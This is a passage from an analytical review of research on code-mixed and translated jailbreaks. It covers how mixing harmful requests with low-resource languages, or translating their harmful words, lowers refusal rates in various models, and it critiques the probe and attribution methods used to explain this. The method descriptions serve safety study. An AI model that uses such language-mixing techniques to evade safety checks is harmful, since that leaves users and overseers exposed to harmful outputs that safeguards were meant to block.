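- In a repeated translation, the prompt has gone into the other language, back into English and into the other language again, which leaves traces of machine translation.

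One of the harmless prompts asks for a letter "encouraging peace and support toward" a group. The mixed version translates only those five words and leaves the rest of the sentence in English, so English is the matrix language of the mixed prompts. In the Japanese example, the translated words follow one another without the particles that would join them. Bilingual people would not write the mixed prompts this way.

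### Refusals by resource group

The researchers sorted the languages into four groups by how much training data they have, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. When the whole prompt was translated, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the high-resource group. In the lowest-resource group, the average failure rate was close to 80% for Llama, 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya.

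With mixed prompts, the differences between groups were much smaller, and all three models failed to refuse at moderate to high rates in every group. The paper describes this pattern without giving group averages, but it is clear enough that refusal depends less on a language's resources for mixed prompts than for full translations.

Over all four kinds of rewording, the largest change came between the second group and the third. The table gives the share of combinations of language and rewording in which each model mostly refused:

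| Resource group | Llama | Qwen | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Medium-high | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| Medium-low | 31% | 50% | 31% |

Some of the other figures look wrong. The paper reports that Aya mostly answered in 95% of the lowest group's combinations, which would be 19 of 20. But it also reports that Aya refused all the romanised requests in two of that group's languages, which leaves at most 18. Both languages already use Latin letters, so romanising them should change little except the accents. Yet Qwen failed to refuse at least 75% of the full translations in these languages and refused all the romanised versions. Ifebi and colleagues attribute such results to script, but a processing fault seems at least as likely.

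The measure of failure is also broad because, as in the work by Wang and colleagues, it includes any reply that a classifier did not label a refusal. The researchers excluded replies that were very short, garbled or in the wrong language, but they didn't check whether the rest addressed the request. A model that can't read the translated phrase may write something harmless based on the English words around it, and that reply would still count as a failure.

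The differences between groups may be smaller simply because most of each mixed prompt is in English. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests in African languages, found that models gave fewer off-target replies when a prompt contained English fragments, although the rate of harmful answers rose in some cases and fell in others. English context could help a model most in the languages it handles worst, which would narrow the gap between groups without any special effect of mixing languages.

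### Three proposed failures

Ifebi and colleagues propose three ways in which refusal breaks down:

- The model doesn't represent the harm at all. They assign this failure to romanised text and to the lowest-resource languages.
- The model represents the harm, but the signal stays below the threshold for refusal, as Aziz and colleagues also proposed. They assign this failure mainly to full translations in the medium-low group.
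- The mixture disturbs how the model handles the identity of the language. They assign this failure to mixed prompts.

The evidence for the first two comes from full translations. For each language, the researchers trained a probe on activations at the last formatting token after the request to separate the harmful prompts from their twins. The AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards in the three higher groups. It was lower in the lowest group, and close to chance in the late layers for some of those languages. In the medium-low group, the probes could still detect harm from the activations even though the models often failed to refuse.

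The probes' high AUC is weaker evidence of recognition than it appears, because the matched twins differ in exactly the words that make one of them harmful. The researchers say the matching prevents a probe from using surface features, but a probe could still learn that one set mentions violence and the other peace. Harmless prompts that also contain alarming words are a harder test, and probes in some low-resource languages did much worse on it. Each probe also learned from prompts in its own language, so a high AUC doesn't show that the signal lies in the same place as the English one.

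The threshold account predicts that languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. Across languages, the two signals correlated at +0.53 in Qwen, but at −0.68 in Llama and −0.79 in Aya, where a stronger harm signal went with a weaker refusal signal. Ifebi and colleagues leave this discrepancy unresolved. They also set the threshold at 0.95 for every model and layer without explaining why, although the models' scores appear to have different scales. For example, the gap between harmful and harmless English prompts along the main refusal direction was 9.7 in Qwen but 2.8 in Llama.

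In the languages other than English, the average gap along that direction was 5.3 in Qwen, 3.8 in Aya and 0.75 in Llama. The gap was near zero in the lowest-resource group, which is consistent with a loss of the harm signal there. However, the direction transfers to other languages partly because the procedure that adjusted it rewarded large gaps in other languages as well as in English.

### Why probe angles and cosines differ

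The researchers also conclude that harm occupies different directions in different languages, and that harmful content therefore fails to reach the refusal direction. In each language, they combined the weights of probes for two categories of harm into a subspace, which here is a line or a plane. They compared it with the English subspace using the first principal angle, the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other:

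$$\cos\theta_1 = \max_{u \in U,\; v \in V} u \cdot v$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are the two subspaces, and $u$ and $v$ have length 1. Even for the high-resource group, the angle was 40 to 65 degrees, depending on the model, and for the lowest-resource group it was about 85 to 90 degrees. By contrast, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports a cosine near 0.90 between the English harm direction and those of five Indian languages in Sarvam-30B, an angle of about 26 degrees.

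Models and languages differ between the two studies, but the main reason may be that they measure different things. The Sarvam directions are differences of means, which show how activations shift when a prompt is harmful. The weights of a probe show which combination of numbers best separates the two groups. Under simple assumptions about how the activations vary, the best weights are:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

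Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance, which measures how much the activations vary within each group. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight of activations that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to harm.

Suppose harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by (2, 1) on average in both English and Hindi. The two differences of means are identical, so the angle between them is 0. Within each English group, both numbers have a variance of 1, so the English probe has the weights (2, 1). Within each Hindi group, the first number has a variance of 10 and the second has a variance of 1. The Hindi probe therefore has the weights (2/10, 1/1), or (0.2, 1), and is 52 degrees from the English probe.

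The two kinds of direction can be far apart even within one language. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared them for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The cosine between the direction that worked best as a probe and the difference of means was 0.25 to 0.46, an angle of about 63 to 76 degrees. They calculated their probe directions from a formula like the one above, whereas Ifebi and colleagues trained theirs, so the exact angles may not apply to the trained probes.

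This also weakens the conclusion about refusal. In the invented example, let the refusal direction be (1, 0). Harmful prompts in both languages move 2 units along it, so the refusal mechanism receives the same signal from each. But the Hindi probe is 79 degrees from the refusal direction, which would suggest that the Hindi signal hardly reaches it. Researchers need to measure how far the activations themselves move along the refusal direction to find out how much of the harm signal reaches it.

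Limited data can also make the angles between probes larger. Each language has 770 prompts, but each activation contains several thousand numbers, so many different directions can separate the training prompts perfectly. Two probes trained on different halves of the English prompts would probably point in somewhat different directions too. Ifebi and colleagues don't report that angle, so it's unclear how much of the 40 to 65 degrees comes from language. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that their 8,192-dimensional activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 dimensions. The remaining dimensions can add noise to the weights and hide a real similarity between probes.

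One remedy is to weight the comparison by how much the data vary. For probes $u$ and $v$ and the covariance $M$ of the test data, the weighted cosine is:

$$\cos_M(u, v) = \frac{\langle u, v\rangle_M}{\sqrt{\langle u, u\rangle_M\,\langle v, v\rangle_M}} \qquad \text{where } \langle a, b\rangle_M = a^\top M b$$

Two probes with weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 4)/5, or −0.6, so they seem nearly opposed. But if the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of only 0.01, their variance-weighted cosine is (1 − 0.04)/(1 + 0.04), or 0.92. The probes' weights differ only on the second input, which hardly varies, so they rank prompts in nearly the same order.

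*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested how well the weighted and ordinary cosines predict whether a probe works on a new dataset. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in AUC in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%. The probes covered truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, not harm in different languages, but the method would also allow the same test on Minionese.

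The choice of layer is a less likely explanation for the large angles. Ivanova found that similarity to English can peak at different depths in different languages, but the angles in Minionese stayed broadly stable across the layers of all three models. Wang and colleagues also found high cosines in models from the Llama and Qwen families when they calculated refusal directions as differences of means. The harm directions could therefore be nearly parallel despite the measured angles of 40 to 65 degrees. Confirming this in these three models would require calculating the differences of means on the same prompts.

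### The language-identity explanation

Ifebi and colleagues argue that failures on mixed prompts are largely independent of how well a model represents the meaning. If poor representation of the translated phrase caused these failures, they should be much more common in lower-resource languages, as they are with full translations, but the researchers found smaller differences between resource groups. They therefore propose that mixing disrupts "language-identification routing".

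They don't define this term. None of the three models is a mixture-of-experts model, so none has a router that could send tokens to the wrong experts. The term presumably means that later processing depends on an internal signal for the prompt's language, and that this signal becomes unclear when a prompt contains two languages.

No internal measurement in the paper tests the idea on mixed prompts. The figures for separation, probe AUC, principal angles, and harm and refusal signals come from full translations. The researchers report the figures for the refusal directions without specifying the kind of prompt, and those figures don't measure language identity. In the appendix, the researchers call the explanation a hypothesis and leave the causal test to future work.

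Mixing languages may still change the language signal. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this with harmless sentences in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers found sparse autoencoder features that respond to particular languages, then placed French and Korean nouns at the end of sentences in another language. The French and Korean features responded less strongly to the nouns after a Spanish beginning than when the nouns stood alone, so a word's language signal depends partly on its context. Park and colleagues also found that mixed questions shift between their single-language versions. Neither result shows that such a change affects refusal.

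The threshold account might be enough to explain the failures. Cahyono (2026) found in *Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement* that mixed wording can lower a prompt's reading on the refusal direction, which would fit that account. A disturbed language signal or a weak representation of the translated phrase could cause a low reading.

### Translating the instruction instead

Minionese always translates the harmful phrase. It therefore can't show whether refusals fall because the prompt contains two languages or because the harmful part is not in English. In October 2026, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, added the missing comparison. They divided each request into the instruction, such as "write an email", and the content that the instruction is about. They then translated one part or the other into the same language and kept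 the rest of the sentence in English. A harmless request would have these two versions:

- Instruction in Spanish: Escribe un correo that explains the library's opening hours.
- Content in Spanish: Write an email that explica el horario de la biblioteca.

Both versions make the same request in the same two languages, with one part translated. If mixing languages alone weakened refusal, both versions should weaken it about equally.

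The researchers sampled 300 harmful requests and kept the 190 for which automatic checks accepted every version. The table gives the refusal rate with the instruction translated minus the rate with the harmful content translated, in percentage points:

| Model | Refusals, all in English | Difference in Spanish | Difference in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | +5.3 | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | +5.3 | −0.5 |
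| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | +13.7 | +2.6 |

A positive number means that the model refused more often when the harmful content stayed in English. Of the eight differences, only Mistral's in Spanish remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Mistral refused 28 of the 190 requests only when the instruction was in Spanish and 2 only when the harmful content was, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. This result came from an exploratory extension that the researchers added after seeing the results for Gemini and DeepSeek.

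In a second analysis of Gemini and DeepSeek, the researchers measured the effect of translating either the harmful content or the instruction, averaging over the languages of the other part. Translating the harmful content lowered refusals by 6 to 8 points in three of the four model-language combinations and by about 1 point in the fourth. Translating the instruction lowered them by only 1 to 2 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect.

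Changing the language of the instruction also creates a mixed prompt, but had little detectable effect in these two models. This is evidence against a simple version of the language-identity explanation. The position of the harmful content seems to matter more than the presence of a second language.

However, the harmful content was also longer than the instruction, averaging 14.3 characters in Chinese compared with 6.1. A longer insertion could disturb the language signal more or leave more room for translation errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe their result as a comparison between complete parts of a request, which does not isolate the effect of each part's role. A fairer test would translate the same amount of text in each part.

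They also checked whether Gemini could identify both parts of each request, which it did for 70.4% of the prompts. When they kept only the harmful requests that Gemini had understood in both versions, the differences were 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese, close to the original 5.3. Failure to understand the requests is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the difference in Gemini.

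Unlike the Minionese measure, this study's measure distinguishes a failure to refuse from a harmful answer. In Mistral's Spanish prompts, usable harmful content was 11.1 points more common when the harmful part was in Spanish, so most of the drop in refusals led to harmful replies. Two people also reviewed 185 replies from the four models. The main automatic judge agreed with the final human labels on 182 replies for refusal and 178 for harmful content.

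The test on harmless requests was too small to show whether the effect is specific to harm. It covered 50 requests, and none of the differences was statistically clear. The study also covered only replies, so it can't show where in the model the effect arises.

### What an internal test would need

Minionese already contains most of the prompts for a direct test. Each mixed harmful prompt is paired with a mixed harmless prompt that has the same English frame. Researchers could build a harm direction from the English prompts, apply it unchanged to the mixed pairs, and check whether harmful and harmless prompts differ as much in harm score as they do in English. Singh used the same design for truthfulness in Hinglish.

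If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts both fall but the gap between them stays the same, the model still distinguishes them. If the gap shrinks, the translated phrase carries a weaker harm signal. Versions with a translated instruction would show whether mixing languages in general lowers both scores.

A test of the language-identity explanation also has to change the language signal and measure the effect on refusal. The explanation would have strong support if restoring the English signal in a mixed prompt brought back refusals without changing the harm score. *Qwen-Scope* shows that such an intervention can be selective, at least for a model's output. Subtracting the Chinese feature made unintended switches to Chinese less common, while subtracting the feature for an unrelated language hardly changed how often they occurred.

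*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed the parts of four models' activations that seemed to carry language identity, but probes could still identify the language almost perfectly. If the same removal failed to restore refusals, the result would be harder to interpret than a success, because the model might still be using the remaining language information.

A positive result could also be misleading. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that features for language and for harmful replies overlap in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, so changing one could directly change the other. Gemma would be a better model for the test because its overlap was much smaller, but Ifebi and colleagues did not include it.

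## How much weight harmful words carry in code-mixed questions

The mixed prompts in Minionese are English sentences with one phrase in another language. In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) instead used prompts that take their grammar and about 60% of their content from another language, and the rest from English. They also analysed the mixed prompts themselves, whereas most of the internal measurements for Minionese came from full translations.

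The researchers' method estimates how much each word of a question influences the reply. Harmful words had less influence in many of the mixed questions, and the researchers conclude that the model no longer recognises the harmful intent. If so, the failure occurs at recognition, an earlier stage than Kompella and Mahajan found for prompts in a single language.

### Harmful replies before and after mixing

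The grammar came from Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian or Spanish. A general set of 814 prompts covers widely recognised harms such as extremism and corruption. A second set of about 300, roughly 30 for each culture, concerns local sensitivities such as caste discrimination. Many of the questions express prejudice against a group of people, so a harmful reply is often one that goes along with the prejudice. GPT-4o judged every reply. The table gives the average percentage of harmful replies:

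| Model | General set, English | General set, mixed | Culture-specific set, English | Culture-specific set, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 9.2% | 67.6% | 36.6% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 49.1% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.2% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 84.7% |

Native speakers checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels for mixed prompts and disagreed with 16.7% of the labels for replies in Hindi and 20% for replies in Bengali. If a fifth of all the mixed replies were harmless but labelled harmful, the increases for phi-4B and Mistral on the general set would still be large, but Llama's would almost disappear.

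The samples may also differ. Every English rate for a single language in the general set is a multiple of 1/74, which suggests 74 questions per language. Most of the mixed rates are not, so they probably come from a different number of replies.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of the matrix language itself, because it has no version written wholly in that language. Grammar may matter too, since Park and colleagues found that a model's internal representations of mixed questions are further from those of the English versions when the grammar is not English. The models also answered English questions in English but mixed questions in a mixture of languages.

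### How integrated gradients work

To estimate each word's influence, the researchers used integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method adds up gradients (the effects of small changes to the input numbers) in four steps:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the probability of a particular reply.
2. Start from a baseline that stands for the absence of information. For text, this is usually a prompt in which every token's numbers are zero.
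3. Move from the baseline to the real prompt in small, equal steps, and calculate the gradient for each input number at every step.
4. Average each number's gradients and multiply by the distance that the number moved. Adding up the results for all the numbers in a token gives the token's score.

For input number $x_i$, with baseline $x'_i$ and output $F$, the score is:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

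An example from the paper shows why the gradient at a single point isn't enough. Suppose the output equals the input until the input reaches 1, then stays at 1. Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, which suggests that the input has no influence. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

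The scores for all the words in a prompt add up to the difference between the model's output for the prompt and its output for the baseline. A negative score means the word made the chosen output less likely.

### From influence to saliency drift

Raw scores are hard to compare between prompts, so Banerjee and colleagues rank the words of each prompt by score and take one over the rank. The saliency drift of a word $w$ is its value in the English prompt $x$ minus the value of its counterpart $w'$ in the mixed prompt $x'$:

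$$\Delta(w) = \frac{1}{\text{rank of } w \text{ in } x} - \frac{1}{\text{rank of } w' \text{ in } x'}$$

Take "What time does the library open tomorrow morning?" and "Kal subah library kitne baje open hogi?", with invented ranks for four of the words:

| English word | Rank | Counterpart | Rank | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow | 1 | kal | 4 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| library | 2 | library | 1 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
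| open | 3 | open | 2 | 0.33 − 0.5 = −0.17 |
| morning | 4 | subah | 3 | 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08 |

*Tomorrow* has lost influence and the other three words have gained some. The measure is more sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking. A fall from first to second place gives a drift of 0.5, but a fall from tenth to twentieth gives only 0.05.

The paper presents the results mainly as word clouds, in which a larger word has a higher drift. To avoid negative sizes, the researchers add a constant that brings the lowest drift up to zero, so even a word that gained influence can appear in the cloud. In the example, the constant is 0.5, and *morning*, which gained influence, would appear at 0.42.

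The researchers compared three groups of question pairs from the general set:

| Reply to the English question | Reply to the mixed question | Influence of harmful words after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Not harmful | Harmful | Much lower |
| Harmful | Harmful | Almost unchanged |
| Not harmful | Not harmful | Almost unchanged |

The paper omits the fourth combination because very few pairs fell into it. In one pair from the first group, the score for "destruction", on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 in English to 0.33 for its Hindi counterpart. The scores for two words that stayed in English inside the Hindi sentence also fell, by 0.46 and about 0.5, while the score for the neutral word *sites* barely changed. Unfamiliar vocabulary therefore can't explain the whole drop. However, the comparison may combine two different questions, because the third important English word is *waste* in the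 text but *deface*, with the same English score, in the table for the mixed question.

### Influence on which reply?

Integrated gradients always explain a particular output. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a translation system, the German word *Morgen* depended mostly on "morning" and *und* mostly on "and". An input word can therefore be important for one part of the output and unimportant for another.

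For a chatbot, the output is usually the whole reply. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains the log-probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, which is the sum over the reply's tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Banerjee and colleagues likewise define saliency as influence on the model's output. In the first group of pairs, the English scores therefore measure influence on a refusal or a neutral reply, while the code-mixed scores measure influence on a harmful one. Because both the prompt and the reply differ, the drift in scores could come from either.

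Suppose a model could answer the English library question with either "I can't see tomorrow's timetable" or "The library usually opens at nine". *Tomorrow* could easily rank first for the first reply and fourth for the second, which gives a drift of 0.75. Yet the question is the same in both cases, and so are the model's activations for it, because the model processes the question before it writes the reply. We therefore couldn't tell from the drift whether the model had understood *tomorrow*.

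Harmful words could behave in the same way. They are a main reason models refuse, so they should strongly influence a refusal. If the model doesn't refuse, there is no refusal for them to influence. A harmful word that makes a harmful reply less likely would have a negative score. The paper's formula ranks the signed scores, so this word would fall to the bottom even though the model had reacted strongly to it.

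The three groups can't show whether the harmful words' loss of influence caused the harmful replies or the change in reply caused the loss of influence. All the pairs involve mixing, but influence fell sharply only where the reply went from harmless to harmful, as we would expect under either explanation.

The second group fits neither explanation well. Harmful words in this group kept their influence even when the model gave harmful replies, so a harmful reply doesn't automatically reduce that influence. But a harmful word can be influential because it identifies the topic of the answer, so strong influence isn't evidence that the model recognised harm, and it clearly wasn't enough to produce a safe reply.

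### Two more ways to lose influence

Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an attribution score has no fixed meaning until researchers specify what it explains and which words can receive credit. One complication is that each new token depends on the model's own earlier words as well as on the prompt. Nguyen measured this in OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, on 120 factual questions. The model's earlier words accounted for 29% of the total influence on the next token, and the question accounted for 25%.

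A harmful answer tends to repeat words from the question. Later parts of the answer can then depend on the repeated word instead of the one in the question, which would lower the score of the question's word. This is less likely in a short refusal. The size of the effect would depend on how the researchers treated the earlier words of the reply.

Tokenisation could also lower a word's rank. If a Hindi word scores 6 in total but the tokeniser splits it into three fragments scoring 2 each, a whole English word with a score of 3 would rank above every fragment, although the Hindi word has twice as much influence. Adding up the fragments' scores before ranking avoids this problem. The paper's formula ranks individual tokens and assumes that each one has a counterpart, which is rarely true of a translation. But splitting can't explain why words that stayed in English also fell in rank.

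### Translating only the most toxic words

Banerjee and colleagues also tried to reproduce the failure by changing fewer words. They used an automatic toxicity score to find the words that contributed most to an English question's toxicity. They then translated one to six of these words, left the rest of the question in English and asked for a mixed-language reply.

Mistral gave far fewer harmful replies when only one or two words of a question were translated than when the question was fully mixed. In one language, the rate fell from 64% for fully mixed questions to 28% with one word translated and 18% with two, about the same as for English questions. In another, it fell from 76% to 39% with two words translated, which was still twice the English rate. If the models failed because they couldn't read harm in the translated words, translating those words alone should have been enough to produce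 similar rates to full mixing.

The researchers infer that the words around the toxic ones help the model recognise the intent. This is reasonable, but it weakens their argument from the word clouds that the central failure is harmful words losing influence. They report only the replies for this test, so it isn't known whether the translated words lost influence. Some replies may also have been harmless because the model misunderstood a translated word.

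### A measurement that would decide

One improvement would be to measure how strongly each harmful word supports the same refusal sentence after the English question and after the mixed one. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes software that can do this, since it can attribute either the model's own reply or a text that the researcher chooses. Nguyen similarly recommends checking attribution scores by removing words from the prompt and scoring the original reply again, without letting the model write a new one.

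Fixing the reply would remove the main confound, but the scores would still measure influence on a refusal, not recognition of harm.

To test whether the model still recognizes harm in these prompts, their harm scores can be compared, before the reply begins, with those of matched harmless prompts in the same mixture. Minionese would also allow this comparison. If mixing leaves the gap between the scores intact, the drift is probably a result of the missing refusal. If mixing removes the gap, Banerjee and colleagues are probably right that recognition fails. The most useful prompts for this test are those that received a safe reply in English and a harmful one when mixed.

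### The later version and its repair

The first version of the paper, from May 2025, ends by suggesting that translating selected high-risk words could keep replies safe. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Its abstract reports that a translation-based repair recovers about 80% of the safety lost to code-mixing.

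*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026), by three of the researchers, describes the repair differently, as detecting saliency drift and restoring the influence of harm-bearing words. The two descriptions may be compatible, because calculating the drift requires an English version of the prompt. But they suggest different experiments, because translation replaces the text that the model reads. A method that raised a word's influence without changing the text would test the proposed mechanism more directly.

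According to the summary, harmful replies also rise from about 9% to 69%, and to more than 90% in some cases. The 9% and 69% figures match phi-4B, which had the lowest English rate of the three models. In the first version, rates above 90% occur only for Llama and Mistral on the culture-specific set, where the English questions already led to harmful replies 77–91% of the time, so mixing added relatively little. The summary adds that the failures also appear in mixed text written by real users, so they are less likely to come only from the artificial 60:40 mixture.

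If harmful replies rise from 9% in English to 69% in code-mixed prompts, reversing 80% of that 60-point increase would bring the rate down to 21%, still more than twice the English rate. That would be a large practical improvement, and it would show that most of the failures depend on the wording of the request rather than its meaning.

If translating mixed-language prompts into English restored refusals, that would be weak evidence about whether the model had recognised the harm in the original text. After translation, the model reads an English request, which it was already fairly good at refusing. Refusals would return whether it had missed the harm in the mixed text or recognised it without refusing. A good translation does show that the mixed prompt contained enough information to recover the request, but if a separate program does the translating, it doesn't show that the chat model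 had recovered it.

Safety filters provide more direct evidence that mixing languages can interfere with recognising harm, because they classify prompts and don't write replies. *Going PLACES* (2026) tested two filters on prompts for image generators, including mixed-language prompts that participants had written. It compared the filters' verdicts on the original prompts with their verdicts after Google Translate had put the non-English parts into English. In one comparison, about a quarter of the prompts that a filter flagged as unsafe in English passed as safe in their mixed form, because the filter missed the harm or scored it below its cutoff. The chat models in Banerjee and colleagues' study are separate systems and might still recognise harm that a filter misses.

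## Whether the model understood the mixed-language request

A model can't judge what a request would lead to unless it understands what the request asks for. Suppose a model reads "Kal subah library kitne baje open hogi?" and doesn't understand *kal subah* ("tomorrow morning") or *kitne baje* ("what time"). It still understands *library* and *open*, so it might reply by explaining what libraries are for. If a request were harmful and the model missed the words that made it so, it would find nothing to refuse, however good its safety training was.

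### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Many studies sort replies into two groups but disagree on where a confused reply belongs. Ifebi and colleagues count nearly every reply that isn't a refusal as a failure, while other studies count every reply that isn't harmful as safe.

In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a volunteer team gave Tiny Aya Global, an open multilingual model, harmful requests that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. The model refused 66% of them. About 30% of its replies were in the wrong language, translated the request instead of answering it, or made no sense, and the remaining 4% or so were harmful. The failure rate is therefore about 4% if only harmful answers count, and 34% if everything except a refusal counts.

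The team labels 30% of the replies "confused". It expects refusals or harmful answers to replace them as models get better at reading mixed-language text, but can't predict which. The label doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the request, since a reply in the wrong language can still answer it. The account also gives no sample size.

One remedy is to measure two things separately, as Zhou and colleagues note that Shen and colleagues did in 2024 for prompts in one language:

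$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{relevant}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{relevant})$$

A relevant reply here is either a refusal or an answer to the request. If a model understands fewer requests, a smaller share of its replies are relevant, so the overall rate of harmful replies can stay flat even while the share of relevant replies that are harmful rises.

### English words in African-language requests

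*TukaBench* has a separate label for off-target replies, which neither refuse nor carry out the request. The benchmark covers English and seven African languages. These are averages over 16 models and, outside English, six languages, with every prompt in a single language:

| Prompts | Refused | Harmful | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.1% | 15.8% | 6.1% |
| African languages | 62.7% | 17.2% | 20.1% |

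Refusals fell by 15.4 percentage points, but harmful replies rose by only 1.4 points. Off-target replies replaced nearly all of the lost refusals. Relevant replies fell from 94% to 80%, while the harmful share of relevant replies rose from 17% to 22%.

For the mixed-language test, the researchers took 343 requests that people in Nigeria had written about local situations. A language model mixed each one with English in six languages, and a bilingual speaker of each language corrected whatever sounded unnatural. Seven models have results for all three versions of these requests, with the following averages:

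| Version | Refused | Harmful | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 20.6% | 6.7% |
| Mixed | 70.0% | 17.4% | 12.6% |
| African language only | 59.7% | 19.6% | 20.6% |

The mixed versions fall between the other two on refusals and off-target replies, and the rate of harmful replies differs little across versions. The refusal rate in the English row may be unusually low because the researchers had used GPT-5.2 to filter out requests that it refused easily.

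Fourteen models answered the mixed versions. Twelve of them gave off-target replies less often than they did to prompts wholly in an African language, and two did so more often. Harmful replies rose in four models and fell in ten, in all but two cases by less than four points.

One exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose harmful replies fell by more than seven points while its refusals rose from 42% to 65%. The other was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose off-target replies fell from 60% to 9% when the prompts contained English. Its refusals rose from 37% to 64% and its harmful replies from 3% to 27%, so each accounted for about half of that drop. If the English words helped the model understand the requests, then understanding made refusal possible but didn't ensure it. The 3% harmful rate for prompts without English isn't evidence of safety, because 60% of the replies to those prompts were off-target.

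Not every off-target reply comes from misunderstanding, though. The automatic judge also labeled incomplete and evasive replies as off-target, and Gemini gave off-target replies to 22% of harmful requests in English, which it certainly understands. Harmless requests are better evidence of misunderstanding because they give a model no reason to refuse. Across eight models, off-target replies to harmless requests rose from 13% in English to 28% in African languages, which points to a general problem with those languages. The benchmark has no harmless mixed-language requests, so it doesn't measure how much English words help with them.

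The judge is also unreliable in these languages. It agreed with the majority of native speakers on only 65% of the replies they checked, all of them to single-language prompts. Differences of two or three points in the mixed-language results could easily be noise.

### Asking the model what the request meant

A more direct approach is to test understanding separately. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied models that can open a web page before answering. They used 296 harmful requests in seven languages, each written entirely in one language. In a separate run without the web page, they asked each model to summarise the request in one English sentence and label it harmful or safe. GPT-4o then checked whether the summary had the same goal as the original request.

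The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, recovered 99.2% of the goals in English but only 10.0–48.4% in the four lower-resource languages. They labelled 67% of the English requests harmful, compared with 33–49% in those four languages. Most of this drop came from failing to understand the requests rather than failing to recognise harm. Among the requests they understood, the models labelled 58–72% harmful, which is close to the English rate.

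The models also labelled as harmful roughly a third of the requests they had misunderstood, a figure calculated from the other rates. One alarming word may be enough for that label, so a model doesn't always need to understand the full request to recognise danger. The models may also tend to call text harmful when they can't read it.

The researchers then compared understanding with the answers that the models gave after opening a page. The rates of refusals and unusable answers are estimates from an automatic audit, and a small remainder was borderline:

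| Models and requests | Goal understood | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–14B, English | 99.0% | 64.3% | 25.7% | 8.2% |
| 3–14B, lower-resource languages | 32.0% | 52.7% | 24.1% | 22.0% |
| Closed models, English | 99.8% | 46.5% | 47.9% | 3.2% |
| Closed models, lower-resource languages | 87.6% | 60.7% | 32.4% | 5.1% |

The small models seem safer outside English because they gave more unusable answers, not because they refused more often. The closed models still understood most requests, yet refused fewer of them and gave more harmful answers, so misunderstanding can't be the main reason for their failures.

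In the small models, the fall in harmful answers came mainly from requests they had misunderstood. Nawal and colleagues compared requests in English with the same requests translated into lower-resource languages, leaving out those that asked for copyrighted text. After translation, the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 67.9% to 71.0%, when the model had understood the translated request, but fell from 63.8% to 53.7% when it had not. With the copyright requests included, the share fell in both groups.

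More than half of the answers to misunderstood requests were harmful, probably because the web page was in English and contained the harmful material. A model could repeat the page without understanding the request, so a harmful answer in this experiment doesn't prove that the model understood the request.

Another part of the study paired an English request with a translated page and varied only the language in which the model had to answer. In the four closed models, harmful answers rose from 50.3% when the required language was English to 57.4% when it was the page's language. The request was the same English text both times, so a failure to read it can't explain the increase. This fits the evidence from Sarvam-30B that the process leading to refusal can fail while a model is writing, after it has recognised the harm.

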